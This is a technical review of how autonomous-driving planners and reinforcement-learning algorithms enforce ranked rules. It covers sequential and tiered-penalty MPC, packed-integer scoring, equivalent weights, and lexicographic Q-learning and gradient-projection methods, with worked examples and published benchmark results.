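Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) say in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* that these programs can run about a thousand times a second. They are fast partly because they are convex, which means that any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and the solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Driving problems usually aren't convex. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths runs into it. Each priority level then needs a slower, nonlinear optimisation. Hajieghrary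 and colleagues add that working through the levels makes it harder to save time by starting each search from the previous plan.

### Giving up the least important rules first

Other planners try to keep every rule and break some only when they have to. In minimum-violation planning, which Tumova and colleagues developed in 2013, the robot looks for the plan that breaks the least important rules by the least amount.

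Planners of this kind often use a weighted automaton for each rule, a small state machine that reads a trajectory step by step and adds a penalty whenever a step breaks the rule. A route-finding algorithm can then compare partial routes lexicographically as it extends them. This works only if the penalty for a route is the sum of the penalties for its parts. Halder and colleagues point out that the robustness scores of signal temporal logic don't add up, since a rule's score may depend on the single worst moment.

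Xiao and colleagues object that earlier work on minimum violation ignored how vehicles move or used very simple models of it. Their own method turns each rule into a limit on what the car may do now, using a control barrier function. Let $b$ be the distance to a parked vehicle beyond the required clearance, so that the car keeps the rule as long as $b \ge 0$. If $b$ starts out positive, it stays that way as long as the car always respects

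$$\dot b + \alpha b \ge 0$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, a car with 20 metres to spare may approach at up to 10 m/s. With 2 metres to spare it may approach at 1 m/s, and with none it may not get any closer. Because a car controls its acceleration and not its speed directly, Xiao and colleagues apply the condition repeatedly until the controls appear in it. The result is linear in the controls, so the planner needs only a quadratic program for each short interval.

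On the first attempt, the planner includes every rule. If the programs have a solution, the planner stops. Otherwise it relaxes rules, starting with the lowest-ranked, adds the size of each relaxation to the cost it is minimising, and tries again. Physical limits such as maximum braking are never relaxed. Suppose the broken-down vehicle leaves too little room to pass within the lane, and the rules are ranked no collision, then progress, then lane keeping. The first attempt fails, so the planner relaxes lane keeping and crosses the line as little as possible.

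This method is efficient if conflicts are rare, because most plans succeed on the first attempt. It is slowest when the car can follow only its most important rules, which is probably when it most needs a quick answer. Each program also covers only the present interval, so a car can follow every rule now but be unable to a moment later. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is useful only if the programs have a solution at every step.

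They also use the method to judge trajectories after the fact. A trajectory fails if the planner can find another that violates the priority structure less. A regulator could use this test to check a company's cars, and the test would not have to run in real time.

Veer and colleagues (2023) avoid repeated attempts by using a single reward that respects the rule hierarchy. For example, if a car either keeps or breaks each of three rules, keeping them could earn 4, 2 and 1 points in order of priority. Keeping only the top rule then earns 4 points, more than the 3 points for keeping both of the others. The trajectory with the most points is therefore always the one that ranks first.

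### Packing the ranking into one integer

Halder and colleagues do something similar for rules that a car can break by different amounts. They round each violation score to a whole-number level and write the level in binary. They then join the binary numbers together, with the top rule in the leading bits, and read the result as one integer:

$$s(y) = \sum_{i} \ell_i(y)\, 2^{B_i}$$

Here $\ell_i(y)$ is the level for rule $i$, and $B_i is the total number of bits allotted to the rules below it. A rule with levels from 0 to $m$ gets enough bits to hold $m$, so its level cannot overflow into the bits of the rule above. Comparing two of these integers therefore gives the same result as comparing the levels rule by rule.

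In the worked case, suppose the objectives are ranked safety, law, comfort and speed, and each has three bits, which allow levels from 0 to 7. Each level spans 3 per million of collision risk for safety, 7 seconds over the solid line for law, 2 m/s³ of jerk for comfort and 10 seconds of delay for speed. The planner rounds down to a whole level and caps levels at 7.

| Plan | Levels | Bits | Score |
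|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0, 0, 0, 7 | 000 000 000 111 | 7 |
| Pass slowly | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 000 000 000 001 | 1 |
| Pass fast | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 001 000 001 000 | 520 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 111 000 000 000 | 3,584 |

The car passes slowly because of the rounding, whereas a strict safety-first order would make it wait. Risks of 1 and 2 per million both round to level 0, as do 0 and 6 seconds over the line, so the two plans tie until the planner compares their delays. If one level covered 2 per million instead of 3, the slow pass would move up to level 1 on safety and score 513, and the car would wait for five minutes. The width of the levels therefore affects how much extra risk the planner allows to avoid a delay, even if the designer chose the width only to save bits and never specified a tolerance.

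The cap also hides differences in risk, because every risk of 21 per million or more gets level 7. Squeezing past would tie on safety with a plan ten times as dangerous, and if those were the only two plans available, the lower objectives would decide between them. The levels need to extend beyond any risk the car might have to compare.

Halder and colleagues give exact compliance its own level, and the levels above it can differ in width. Suppose the planner keeps the widths in the example but rounds every score above zero up instead of down. Waiting then scores 527 and the slow pass 586, so the car waits. The two plans still tie on safety, but the slow pass now counts as breaking the law. If speed ranked above the law, waiting would score 961 and the slow pass 649, so the car would pass.

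In the experiments on traffic scenarios, the top two rules covered the car's physical limits and collisions, and each had only one level of violation. The planner therefore treated all collisions as equally bad. If every trajectory it found ended in a collision, it would choose between them by lower rules, such as staying in the lane, even if one impact was much harder than another. Halder and colleagues note that designers can give these two rules more levels. The top two rules needed one bit each, and the other ten had 31 levels of violation and needed five bits each, so the whole ranking took 52 bits and would fit into a 64-bit integer.

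To see how much rounding distorts a ranking, they built an artificial problem with eight rules, for which they could calculate the exact answer. In one version, with five levels of violation per rule, the plan chosen by the rounded ranking broke the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to keep the third rule. The plan chosen by the exact ranking had to break the third. Across 10,000 random versions, finer levels reduced such unnecessary violations. A designer who wants strict priority will treat these violations as errors, but a designer who thinks strict priority goes too far may prefer the rounded plan.

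### Searching for the lowest score

The packed score jumps from one whole number to another, so it has no slope for a solver to follow. Halder and colleagues search by sampling instead, with a method called model predictive path integral control:

1. Start with a guess at the steering and acceleration over the next 3 seconds.
2. Add random changes to produce 1,000 variants, simulate each with a model of the car, and score the resulting trajectories.
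3. Move the guess towards an average of the variants in which low scores count most.
4. Repeat until there have been 20 rounds, making the random changes smaller each time and reducing the number of variants to 100 by the end.
5. Return the best trajectory found in any round.

The solver tries about 11,000 trajectories in total, but no finite number can guarantee that it finds the best one. In the artificial problems, an earlier version found the best possible score in 63% of cases, and its scores were 4.1% too high on average. The improved version reduced the average excess to 0.26%. That figure mostly reflects the highest-ranked rule that a plan breaks, because this rule supplies the score's leading bits, so it is a poor measure of how well the solver handles lower-ranked rules.

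They then tested the planner on 1,750 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark. When the sequential method found a plan, the two methods' plans were nearly identical in quality. With about the same number of sampled trajectories, the new solver did at least as well as each of five other solvers in 74% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the solver. The strongest of the five found a better plan in about a quarter of the scenarios.

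The planner takes 0.38 seconds on a workstation, which is much less than 4.9 seconds but still too long for continuous replanning, because the car is meant to replan after each 0.2-second step of the plan. At 15 m/s, it would travel 5.7 metres before the new plan was ready. This delay can go unnoticed in simulated tests because the simulation can pause while the planner works.

In one of the harder scenarios, the car was turning left at a busy junction with an ambulance approaching from behind. It moved right to let the ambulance pass, returned to its lane and started to cross, but had to brake hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it. The planner predicted the movements of others by assuming they would keep their current velocity, so it couldn't have predicted the driver's sudden move even with a better ranking.

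### When ordinary weights give the same plan

A weighted sum needs only one optimisation, but it can produce the ranked plan only if suitable weights exist. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) works out when they do.

Whether a penalty keeps a car within the speed limit depends partly on how the penalty grows. Suppose that each km/h above the limit earns the car 10 points for better performance. If the penalty is $w$ points per km/h, any $w$ above 10 keeps the car exactly at the limit. If the penalty is $w$ times the square of the excess, a tiny excess adds almost no penalty, so the car exceeds the limit by $10/(2w)$ km/h. Raising $w$ from 10 to 1,000 reduces the excess from 0.5 to 0.005 km/h, but no finite $w$ eliminates it.

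With several rules, let $z^{*}$ be the plan that the sequential method finds, $V_i(z)$ the total violation at priority level $i$, and $J(z)$ the cost of poor performance. The weights $w_i$ make $z^{*}$ a best plan for the weighted sum exactly when, for every possible trajectory $z$,

$$J(z) + \sum_i w_i V_i(z) \ \ge\ J(z^{*}) + \sum_i w_i V_i(z^{*})$$

If the problem is convex, the rules are linear and the penalties are proportional to the violations, one linear program is enough to check a given set of weights. Even then, suitable weights may not exist. If the penalties are squared and breaking a rule slightly would improve something else, as in the speeding example, no finite weights give exactly the ranked plan.

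Engineers usually make each weight much larger than the one below it, but this is not always necessary. In one example from the paper, a planner chooses $z_1$ and $z_2$ between 0 and 10 to maximise $2z_1 + z_2$. The first rule is $z_1 + z_2 \le 8$ and the second is $z_1 \le 3$. The ranked plan is $(3, 5)$, and any two weights above 1 produce it, even if they are equal. Because the planner can satisfy both rules, each weight only has to outweigh the gain from breaking its rule. If the rules conflicted, the higher-ranked rule's weight would also have to outweigh any reduction in lower-ranked violations that came from breaking that rule.

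Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated weights for simulated driving scenarios with three priority levels: safety, law and comfort. They found suitable weights for eleven types of scenario. In nine of these, the ratio was about 1:1:1 or 2:1:1, compared with 100:10:1 for weights chosen in the usual way. In three of the nine, the weights were the midpoint of the range searched because a very wide range would have worked, so equal weights were only one of many acceptable choices. In the other two types, the safety weight had to be far larger, at 168 and 1,503 times the others.

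The more serious problem is that the weights soon stop being valid. Weights calculated at one moment were valid at another moment of the same type of scenario in only 85 of 219 comparisons. In one episode sampled every 0.1 seconds, only 9 of 82 sets of weights were still valid at the next step, and none stayed valid for longer than 0.3 seconds. The weights depend on which rules are restricting the car, and this changed at almost every step. The detailed figures come from a single episode, but in the coarser samples, too, no set of weights worked throughout any type of scenario.

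Finding valid weights also requires the ranked plan, which the planner can get only by running the slow sequential method. Because the weights stay valid for only a fraction of a second, each slow calculation supports too few fast ones to gain much.

The researchers tried a compromise in which the car uses stored weights and switches to the sequential method when the pattern of kept and broken rules changes. This check caught only 55% of the cases in which the weights were no longer valid. The median time per plan was 1.14 seconds with weights alone, 6.10 seconds with the compromise and 10.85 seconds with the sequential method. All three were unoptimised prototypes, and none came close to 100 milliseconds.

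Surprisingly, when the researchers compared total violations over whole episodes, the compromise ranked above the sequential method in nine of eleven scenarios and tied in one. They consider this result exploratory. It's possibly because the sequential method finds the best plan for only the next 3 seconds. Solving every short plan exactly doesn't guarantee the best-ranked trip, since a car might avoid a tiny breach now by moving into a position from which it can't avoid a larger one later.

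### Approximating the ranking with tiers of penalties

The July 2026 controller by Hajieghrary and colleagues gives up exact priority in exchange for speed. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. For each tier $j$ and time step $k$, a variable $s_k^{(j)}$ records how far the plan breaks the rules in that tier. Engineers call these variables slacks, but they measure violations and are not the allowances that earlier sections called slack. The controller minimises its ordinary driving costs plus

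$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} \rho_j \sum_k \bigl(s_k^{(j)}\bigr)^2$$

with weights $\rho_j$ of $10^8$, $10^5$, $10^2$ and 1.

Despite these large ratios, the controller may breach a high rule slightly to avoid a larger breach of a lower one. Driving 1 m/s above the speed limit adds $10^5$ penalty points at each step. Going 3.2 centimetres past the permitted road edge adds about the same, because $10^8 \times 0.032^2 \approx 10^5$. The controller would therefore go 2 centimetres past the edge to avoid speeding by 1 m/s, which would violate strict priority. Most people would probably accept that trade, but they might not accept a larger one. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that the penalties only bias the plan towards the ranking.

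The rules in a tier also share one variable, which only has to cover the largest breach. Once the car is half a metre past the permitted road edge, it can also come about 8 centimetres inside its 3-metre collision buffer without adding to the penalty. Sharing limits these variables to 120, which helps the solver finish in time.

The median solving time was 28 milliseconds on a single workstation, but the slowest solution took 5.74 seconds. The researchers then set the solver to stop after 90 milliseconds and return its best attempt. This reduced the longest time to 104 milliseconds, and about 12% of runs reached the limit. An unfinished plan can be physically impossible. In one case, the planned next position was 15.5 metres from where the chosen controls would take the car. The controller therefore discards the planned position and uses a model of the car to calculate where the controls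 would take it.

In 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic, the controller complied with 16 safety and regulatory rules 93.6% of the time on average, compared with 93.7% for the recorded human drivers. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight, the controller's shortfall relative to the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising all the weights to $10^8$ produced a shortfall of 1.03 points, so large penalties were not enough without weights that ranked the tiers.

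The average doesn't show that compliance fell by 2.9 points for staying off surfaces where cars can't drive, by 2.3 for the speed limit and by 2.1 for staying on the road. Compliance rose by 2.6 points for keeping a safe following distance. The controller puts the road edge in its highest tier and following distance in its lowest, so in the average, a gain on a low-priority rule can offset a loss on a high-priority one. The losses were concentrated in the hardest scenarios and disappeared in the half where the car stayed closest to the human driver's path.

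The controller records how far it breaks each rule, so engineers can see which ones it broke. But 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including those on stop signs and giving way at crossings, had no term of their own in the optimisation, so the controller couldn't give them priority.

### Guarantees and speed compared

| Method | What it guarantees | Reported time per plan | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
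| Sequential optimisation | The exact ranking, if every stage finds its optimum | 4.9 s and 10.85 s on average in two studies | A later stage finds no plan that matches the earlier results |
| Packed levels | The exact ranking of the rounded scores, but not the best plan | 0.38 s on average | Rounding hides a difference that matters, or sampling misses the best plan |
| Equivalent weights | The ranked plan at the moment of calculation, in convex problems | 1.14 s (median) | The weights expire by the next step |
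| Tiered penalties | No strict priority | 0.028 s (median), with a longest time of 0.104 s under the limit | A small breach of a high rule buys a larger gain lower down |

Of the two times given for sequential optimisation, the first is a mean and the second is a median. The studies also used different computers, rules and simulators, so it is safest to compare methods within the same study. Within their own studies, packing the levels was 13 times as fast as sequential optimisation, and using stored weights was about 9.5 times as fast.

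Only the tiered controller usually finishes within 100 milliseconds, but it is also the only one that doesn't guarantee that higher-ranked rules take priority. Its speed was measured on a workstation, not on a car's computer. When its solver fails, which happened in 0.58% of cases, the controller brakes gently. Halder and colleagues recommend a more cautious approach for their own planner, in which a human operator or an automatic checker must approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. Because approval takes time, the car needs this manoeuvre ready before it requests approval.

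Engineers could also run the exact method offline on recorded situations to measure how often a fast controller departs from the ranking. They should compare incidents as well as individual moments. In the study of equivalent weights, a planner with conventional weights typically agreed with the sequential method about 99% of the time on whether the car was overlapping another vehicle. But overlaps were rare, so the two could agree nearly all the time and still differ on most overlaps. In a separate set of runs, the sequential method produced 28 episodes of overlap and the planner with conventional weights produced 16, and only 3 episodes matched between the two.

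## Learning algorithms for ranked rewards

The planners described so far start from a model of the car and the road. A robot that learns from experience has no such model, so it tries actions, records the rewards for each objective, and uses those records to estimate what each action is worth.

Suppose a car in a simulator waits behind the broken-down vehicle a million times and passes it slowly a million times. The true collision risk is 1 per million for waiting and 2 per million for passing. There is about a 21% chance that both plans lead to the same number of collisions, and about an 18% chance that waiting leads to more. If waiting leads to more, a car that ranks safety first would choose to pass, which is the more dangerous plan. The car would need about 12 million tries of each plan to separate the two risks by even two standard errors.

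Real ties are just as hard to recognise, because noise makes the safety estimates for two equally safe lanes differ. Under a strict order, the lower objectives then never affect the choice.

These errors can spread down the ranking. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) studies a simpler problem, in which a learner's choices don't affect later ones, and bounds how much reward the learner loses on objective $i$ before it finds the best choices. The bound contains the factor $1 + w + \dots + w^{i-1}$, where $w$ reflects how strongly the effects of priority pass down the ranking. If $w$ is 2, the factor is 1 for the top objective and 15 for the fourth. If $w$ is 0, every objective has the same guarantee.

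### Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard method for a single reward, keeps a table with an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, an experience that gives a value of 60 moves an estimate of 50 to 51.

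Gábor and colleagues adapted this to ranked objectives in 1998, and researchers now call the result thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The designer gives every objective except the last a threshold, $\tau_i$, above which further improvement doesn't count. The robot keeps one table per objective and repeats these steps:

1. Look up the first objective's values for all actions in the current state, and keep the actions with the highest value.
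2. Compare the remaining actions on the second objective, then the third, and so on down the ranking.
3. Take the action that comes out best, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
4. Observe the reward for each objective and update each table, recording $\tau_i$ instead of any value above it.

When the tables settle, the entries for objective $i$ should satisfy

$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a) = \min\Bigl(\tau_i,\ \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_i(s')} \hat{Q}_i(s',a')\bigr]\Bigr)$$

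where $A_i(s')$ contains the actions that the higher objectives leave available. The cap creates ties on purpose, as it did for the donkey that needed only enough food to survive.

### A small maze where it fails

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the method can fail on an ordinary task. A robot has to reach a goal, and its second objective is to avoid bad tiles on the way. The direct route takes two steps but crosses a bad tile, which a four-step detour avoids. The first objective rewards the robot only for reaching the goal, so the designer would expect it to take the detour.

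Suppose the reward and the threshold are both 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. At the start, the direct route is worth 0.9 on the first objective, because its reward arrives one step after the first move. The detour is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Neither value reaches the threshold, so the robot takes the direct route, which has the higher value, and crosses the bad tile. Lowering the threshold doesn't help. At 0.5, the table records 0.5 for the move into the goal, and discounting gives 0.45 for the direct route and about 0.36 for the detour. Only the final move reaches the threshold, so the second objective never affects the route.

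Without discounting, by contrast, every action meets the threshold, because the goal is reachable from everywhere. The robot can then satisfy its second objective, avoiding the bad tiles, by pushing against a wall forever. This wouldn't happen if the second objective were a short travel time, because standing still would increase that time.

A later version of the method, which Li and Czarnecki developed for urban driving, replaces thresholds with slack on each action. The slack must be at least $0.9 - 0.729 = 0.171$ to allow the detour at the start. But in the last cell of the detour, moving into the goal is worth 1 and pushing against the wall is worth 0.9, so the slack must be below 0.1 to rule out pushing against the wall. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that no slack meets both conditions unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, but designers usually set $\gamma$ close to 1.

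The tables mislead the robot because their values are calculated as if it will follow the best route for the first objective after the present action. Pushing against the wall looks acceptable because the robot could still enter the goal on the next step, but the same reasoning then applies again. Tercan and Prabhu instead tried calculating values from the actions chosen under the second objective, but those values oscillated. Moving towards the wall would become acceptable, lose value because the robot never reached the goal, become unacceptable, and then regain its value.

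Slack can also permit the wrong detours when the robot reaches its goal. In a longer maze, avoiding any row of bad tiles takes two extra steps, and some rows are worse than others. A two-step detour lowers the value by 0.171 near the goal, but by only about 0.139 two rows away from it. Slack large enough to let the robot avoid a very bad row near the goal therefore also lets it avoid a mildly bad row earlier, where the designer might have preferred to save time.

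In 2011, Vamplew and colleagues found another failure, which occurs when the top objective has rewards along the way. Suppose a robot driver has $50 for tolls and wants the most enjoyable trip within that budget. The right road at a junction depends on how much money is left, but the table has only one entry for each road at each junction. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding the remaining money to the state. The robot can then learn from a single reward, which is positive if it arrives within budget and negative if it overspends.

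That solution can make learning harder. Until the robot learns to stay within its budget, every arrival earns a penalty, so it may learn never to arrive. With several limits, the designer also has to find out how many the robot can meet together. The designer could add them one at a time in order of priority, but if learning stalls, it is hard to tell whether the task is impossible or just needs more training.

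### Tolerances and convergence

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) returns to strict priority and proves conditions under which learning can achieve it. Its value-based algorithm keeps a table of values for each objective and treats actions as tied if their values are within a small tolerance, $\tau$, of the best. This gives each action some slack, but the slack is meant to absorb estimation error, not to permit real losses.

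The algorithm converges to a policy that is best under the ranking if:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded;
- the robot discounts future rewards, or every policy eventually ends the task;
- the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace;
- the tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions.

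The last condition presumably refers to the smallest difference above zero. If it included zero, no tolerance could meet it when two actions tie exactly, which is the only time a strict order uses the lower objectives. But the designer usually can't know the smallest nonzero difference in advance. For the broken-down vehicle, the tolerance would have to be below 1 per million to separate waiting from the slow pass, and the estimates would have to be at least as precise.

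The tolerance can shrink during training, but it must shrink more slowly than the estimates improve. If two equally safe actions have safety estimates that differ by 0.02 and the tolerance has fallen to 0.01, the algorithm rejects one of them. It then updates the tables for law, comfort and speed as if that action were unavailable.

Skalse and colleagues also proved a weaker guarantee for any fixed tolerance. In the long run, the policy falls short of the best ranked policy by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on each of the first two objectives, the same form of bound as in lexicographic value iteration. There is no such limit for the third objective or any below it, because a tolerance on safety may admit an action that does well on the second objective but terribly on the third. A car that ranks safety, law, comfort and speed would have a guarantee only for safety and law.

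Researchers still use this kind of action selection. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns separate values for breaking norms and for its task. The agent gets −1 for each violation, so maximising the first value minimises the expected number of violations. It then minimises non-compliance with norms that it has overridden, and maximises its task reward last.

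### Reusing what the robot has learned

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) proposed learning the objectives one at a time. As in lexicographic value iteration, the robot pursues each objective using only actions that are nearly optimal for the higher ones. Learning a lower objective never changes what the robot has learned about higher ones.

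The method uses soft Q-learning, in which the robot chooses higher-valued actions with higher probability instead of always taking the highest-valued one. It can also learn from data the robot collected while following a different policy. A warehouse robot that has learned to avoid shelves could therefore keep that behavior and learn a new, lower-priority delivery task without starting again.

Restricting actions in advance keeps the robot from sacrificing a higher objective while it learns a lower one, provided its value estimates for the higher objective are accurate. If it has underestimated the danger of a narrow aisle, the error affects every task it learns afterwards. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that the method can fail when the objectives' values have different scales, and that it needs a computationally intensive search over a grid of actions when actions are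 continuous.

### Learning the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods represent the policy by adjustable numbers, $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network, instead of comparing actions in a table. The robot runs its current policy, estimates how small changes to $\theta$ would affect its total reward, and moves $\theta$ along the gradient, the direction that increases that reward fastest.

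Skalse and colleagues developed a ranked version of this too. Let $K_i(\theta)$ be the learner's estimate of how well the policy does on objective $i$, and $k_i$ the level that it has reached on that objective. When the learner improves objective $i$, it maximises

$$K_i(\theta) + \sum_{j<i} \lambda_j\bigl(K_j(\theta) - k_j + \tau\bigr)$$

The multipliers $\lambda_j$ act as adjustable penalties. If safety falls more than $\tau$ below the level reached, its multiplier rises and later updates give safety more weight. At any moment the learner optimizes a weighted sum of the objectives, but it sets the weights itself during training. It also learns higher-ranked objectives at a faster rate, so that they have nearly settled before the lower-ranked ones have much effect.

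They prove that the ranked version keeps the convergence guarantee of the single-objective method it is built on. If that method finds only a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves), so does the ranked version. One of their versions, LPPO, converges to the neighbourhood of a global optimum, but the proof assumes two-layer networks, and the error disappears only as the networks become infinitely wide.

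The researchers compared their ranked algorithms, which minimised cost first and maximised reward second, with three constrained methods. RCPO limits the average cost, AproPO keeps reward and cost within chosen ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times on each of three tasks.

In the first task, a cart had to swing up a pole without leaving a safe region. The ranked algorithms, RCPO and AproPO all became fairly safe, but VaR_AC did less well. Of the safer methods, the value-based ranked algorithm got the most reward, about as much as ordinary learners that ignored the cost. The two ranked policy-gradient methods reduced cost further but got less reward.

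The results were different on a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the robot at 10% of steps. The value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. The ranked policy-gradient methods were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned the most reward. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

In the third task, a car had to cross a junction in dense traffic. It lost 1 point on safety for each collision and gained 10 points on the second objective for reaching its destination. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as a car that acted at random, but still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" because they optimise the second objective when the first is too hard. A car shouldn't get better at reaching its destination if it hasn't learned to avoid collisions, though this behaviour may suit a game. Engineers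 would also need a fixed limit on collisions so that they could reject such a policy.

The comparison also doesn't show that ranking is generally better than setting limits, because the methods had different aims. RCPO only had to keep the average cost in the pole task at or below 10, so it wasn't trained to reduce it further. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and say that ranking is useful when designers want as much safety as possible but don't know how much is achievable. They don't guarantee safe behaviour during training.

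### Projecting gradients

A learner that uses a Lagrange multiplier reacts after safety has fallen. Alternatively, the learner can check each update before applying it and remove the part that would reduce safety.

Suppose that the policy has only two adjustable numbers. The gradient for safety is $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and the gradient for speed is $g_2 = (-1, 2)$. The learner wants to improve speed without reducing safety. The dot product of the two gradients shows how following $g_2$ would affect safety:

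$$g_1 \cdot g_2 = (1)(-1) + (0)(2) = -1$$

It is negative, so following $g_2$ would make the car less safe. The learner removes the harmful part by projection:

$$d = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\, g_1 = (-1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2)$$

Now $g_1 \cdot d = 0$ and $g_2 \cdot d = 4$. To a first approximation, a step of $0.1d$ improves speed by about 0.4 and leaves safety unchanged. A step of $0.1g_2$ would improve speed by about 0.5 but reduce safety by about 0.1.

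Adding the gradients also gives $(0, 2)$, but only because of their relative size. If the designer measured speed in units a tenth as large, $g_2$ would become $(-10, 20)$ and the sum would be $(-9, 20)$, which reduces safety. Projection would give $(0, 20)$, which doesn't reduce safety, so it doesn't require the designer to put safety and speed on a common scale.

The approximation becomes less accurate as steps get larger. Suppose safety is $x - y^2/2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two adjustable numbers, both starting at zero. Its gradient there is $(1, 0)$, as in the example. A step to $(0, 0.2)$ lowers safety by 0.02, which is much less than 0.1, but a strict order allows no loss.

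Tercan and Prabhu deal with this by requiring the direction to make an angle of at most $90° - \Delta$ with the higher objective's gradient, where the designer chooses $\Delta$. The permitted directions form a cone. With $\Delta = 10°$, the projected direction in the example is about $(0.31, 1.77)$. With the same step size, safety now rises by about 0.016 and speed by about 0.32, compared with 0.4 before.

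Their algorithm finds the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold and projects its gradient onto the cones for all the objectives above it. They proved that if the objectives are smooth and concave and the steps are small enough, each step improves the current objective without worsening the higher-ranked ones, until no direction in the cones is left. A neural network's objectives usually aren't concave, so the proof doesn't cover most robots.

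The algorithm could solve mazes on which thresholded Q-learning fails, but not reliably. When avoiding bad tiles ranked first and reaching the goal quickly ranked second, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When reaching the goal ranked first and avoiding bad tiles second, only 4 of 10 runs did so after 4,000 training episodes each.

In another test, the robot had to find the right fruit in a branching tree with 32 endpoints, where each fruit had a different mix of six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning and plain projection ($\Delta = 0$) both failed. Cone projection worked with a suitable $\Delta$, but the results depended heavily on the angle. Tercan and Prabhu think a more stable learning method would reduce this sensitivity.

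### LPPG-RL

Qiu and colleagues published their method in November 2025 for robots with continuous actions, such as steering angles. The name stands for lexicographically projected policy gradient reinforcement learning. With $M$ objectives, it looks for the update direction closest to the gradient of the lowest-ranked one:

$$\min_{d}\ \lVert d - g_M \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot d \ge -\epsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

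The allowance $\epsilon_i$ is normally zero, so to a first approximation no objective may get worse. Unlike cone projection, the method doesn't require an angle or a threshold for each objective.

With three or more objectives, a single round of projections may not be enough. Suppose comfort ranks below safety and speed in the example, and its gradient is $g_3 = (-1, -1)$. Projecting it against safety gives $(0, -1)$. Projecting the result against speed gives $(-0.4, -0.2)$, which would reduce safety again. Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's algorithm, which cycles through the objectives and tracks earlier corrections until it reaches the closest permitted direction. Here that direction is $(0, 0)$, because the car can't improve comfort without losing safety or speed.

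A zero update direction would stop learning. A nonzero direction may still be perpendicular to the gradient of a higher-ranked objective, as $(0, 2)$ is to $(1, 0)$. If that objective is safety, it stays the same even though it could improve.

The researchers address this with subproblem exploration. Before each update, the learner picks a number $N$ at random from 1 to $M$ and considers only the top $N$ objectives. If the resulting direction is zero, it drops the lowest-ranked of these objectives and tries again. In the example, if $N$ is 3, the learner drops comfort and moves along $(0, 2)$. If $N$ is 1, it moves along $(1, 0)$ and improves only safety.

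Qiu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local or global ranked optimum if the step size stays below a limit. For each objective, the step size may be at most

$$\frac{2\, g_i \cdot d}{L_i \lVert d \rVert^2}$$

where $L_i$ measures how sharply the objective can curve. This causes a problem in the example, because $g_1 \cdot d = 0$ makes the limit zero, so the theorem doesn't cover any step along $(0, 2)$. The same is true whenever projection puts the direction exactly on the boundary of what a higher objective permits, which is what projection normally does when two gradients conflict. With a cone of 10°, the limit in the example would be about 0.19 if $L_1$ is 1.

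### Tests of LPPG-RL

The main tests used a simulated robot on a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. Staying on the map ranked first, avoiding the obstacle second and reaching the goal third. Each method trained for a million steps, with ten random seeds. LPPG-RL avoided the obstacle and scored 427 for reaching the goal. Cone projection, LPPO and a version of LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration scored between 704 and 740 for reaching the goal, but they cut through the obstacle, which gave them average obstacle scores between −12 and −20.

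A harder version had two goals in order of priority. These are the average scores, and higher is better:

| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone projection | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Qiu and colleagues rate LPPG-RL best because only it completed all four tasks. But if we compare these averages strictly in order of priority, LPPO comes first and LPPG-RL comes last. LPPO has the highest score for staying on the map, even though it hits the obstacle. Cone projection does at least as well as LPPG-RL on each of the first three objectives and worse only on the fourth.

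The researchers attribute LPPG-RL's missing points on the map objective to leftover exploration noise, which is reasonable, since the differences are within the reported spread. But this means they, too, need a tolerance to decide which scores count as tied. The results show that LPPG-RL can complete several ranked tasks without hand-tuned thresholds, but not that it finds the best policy under a strict order.

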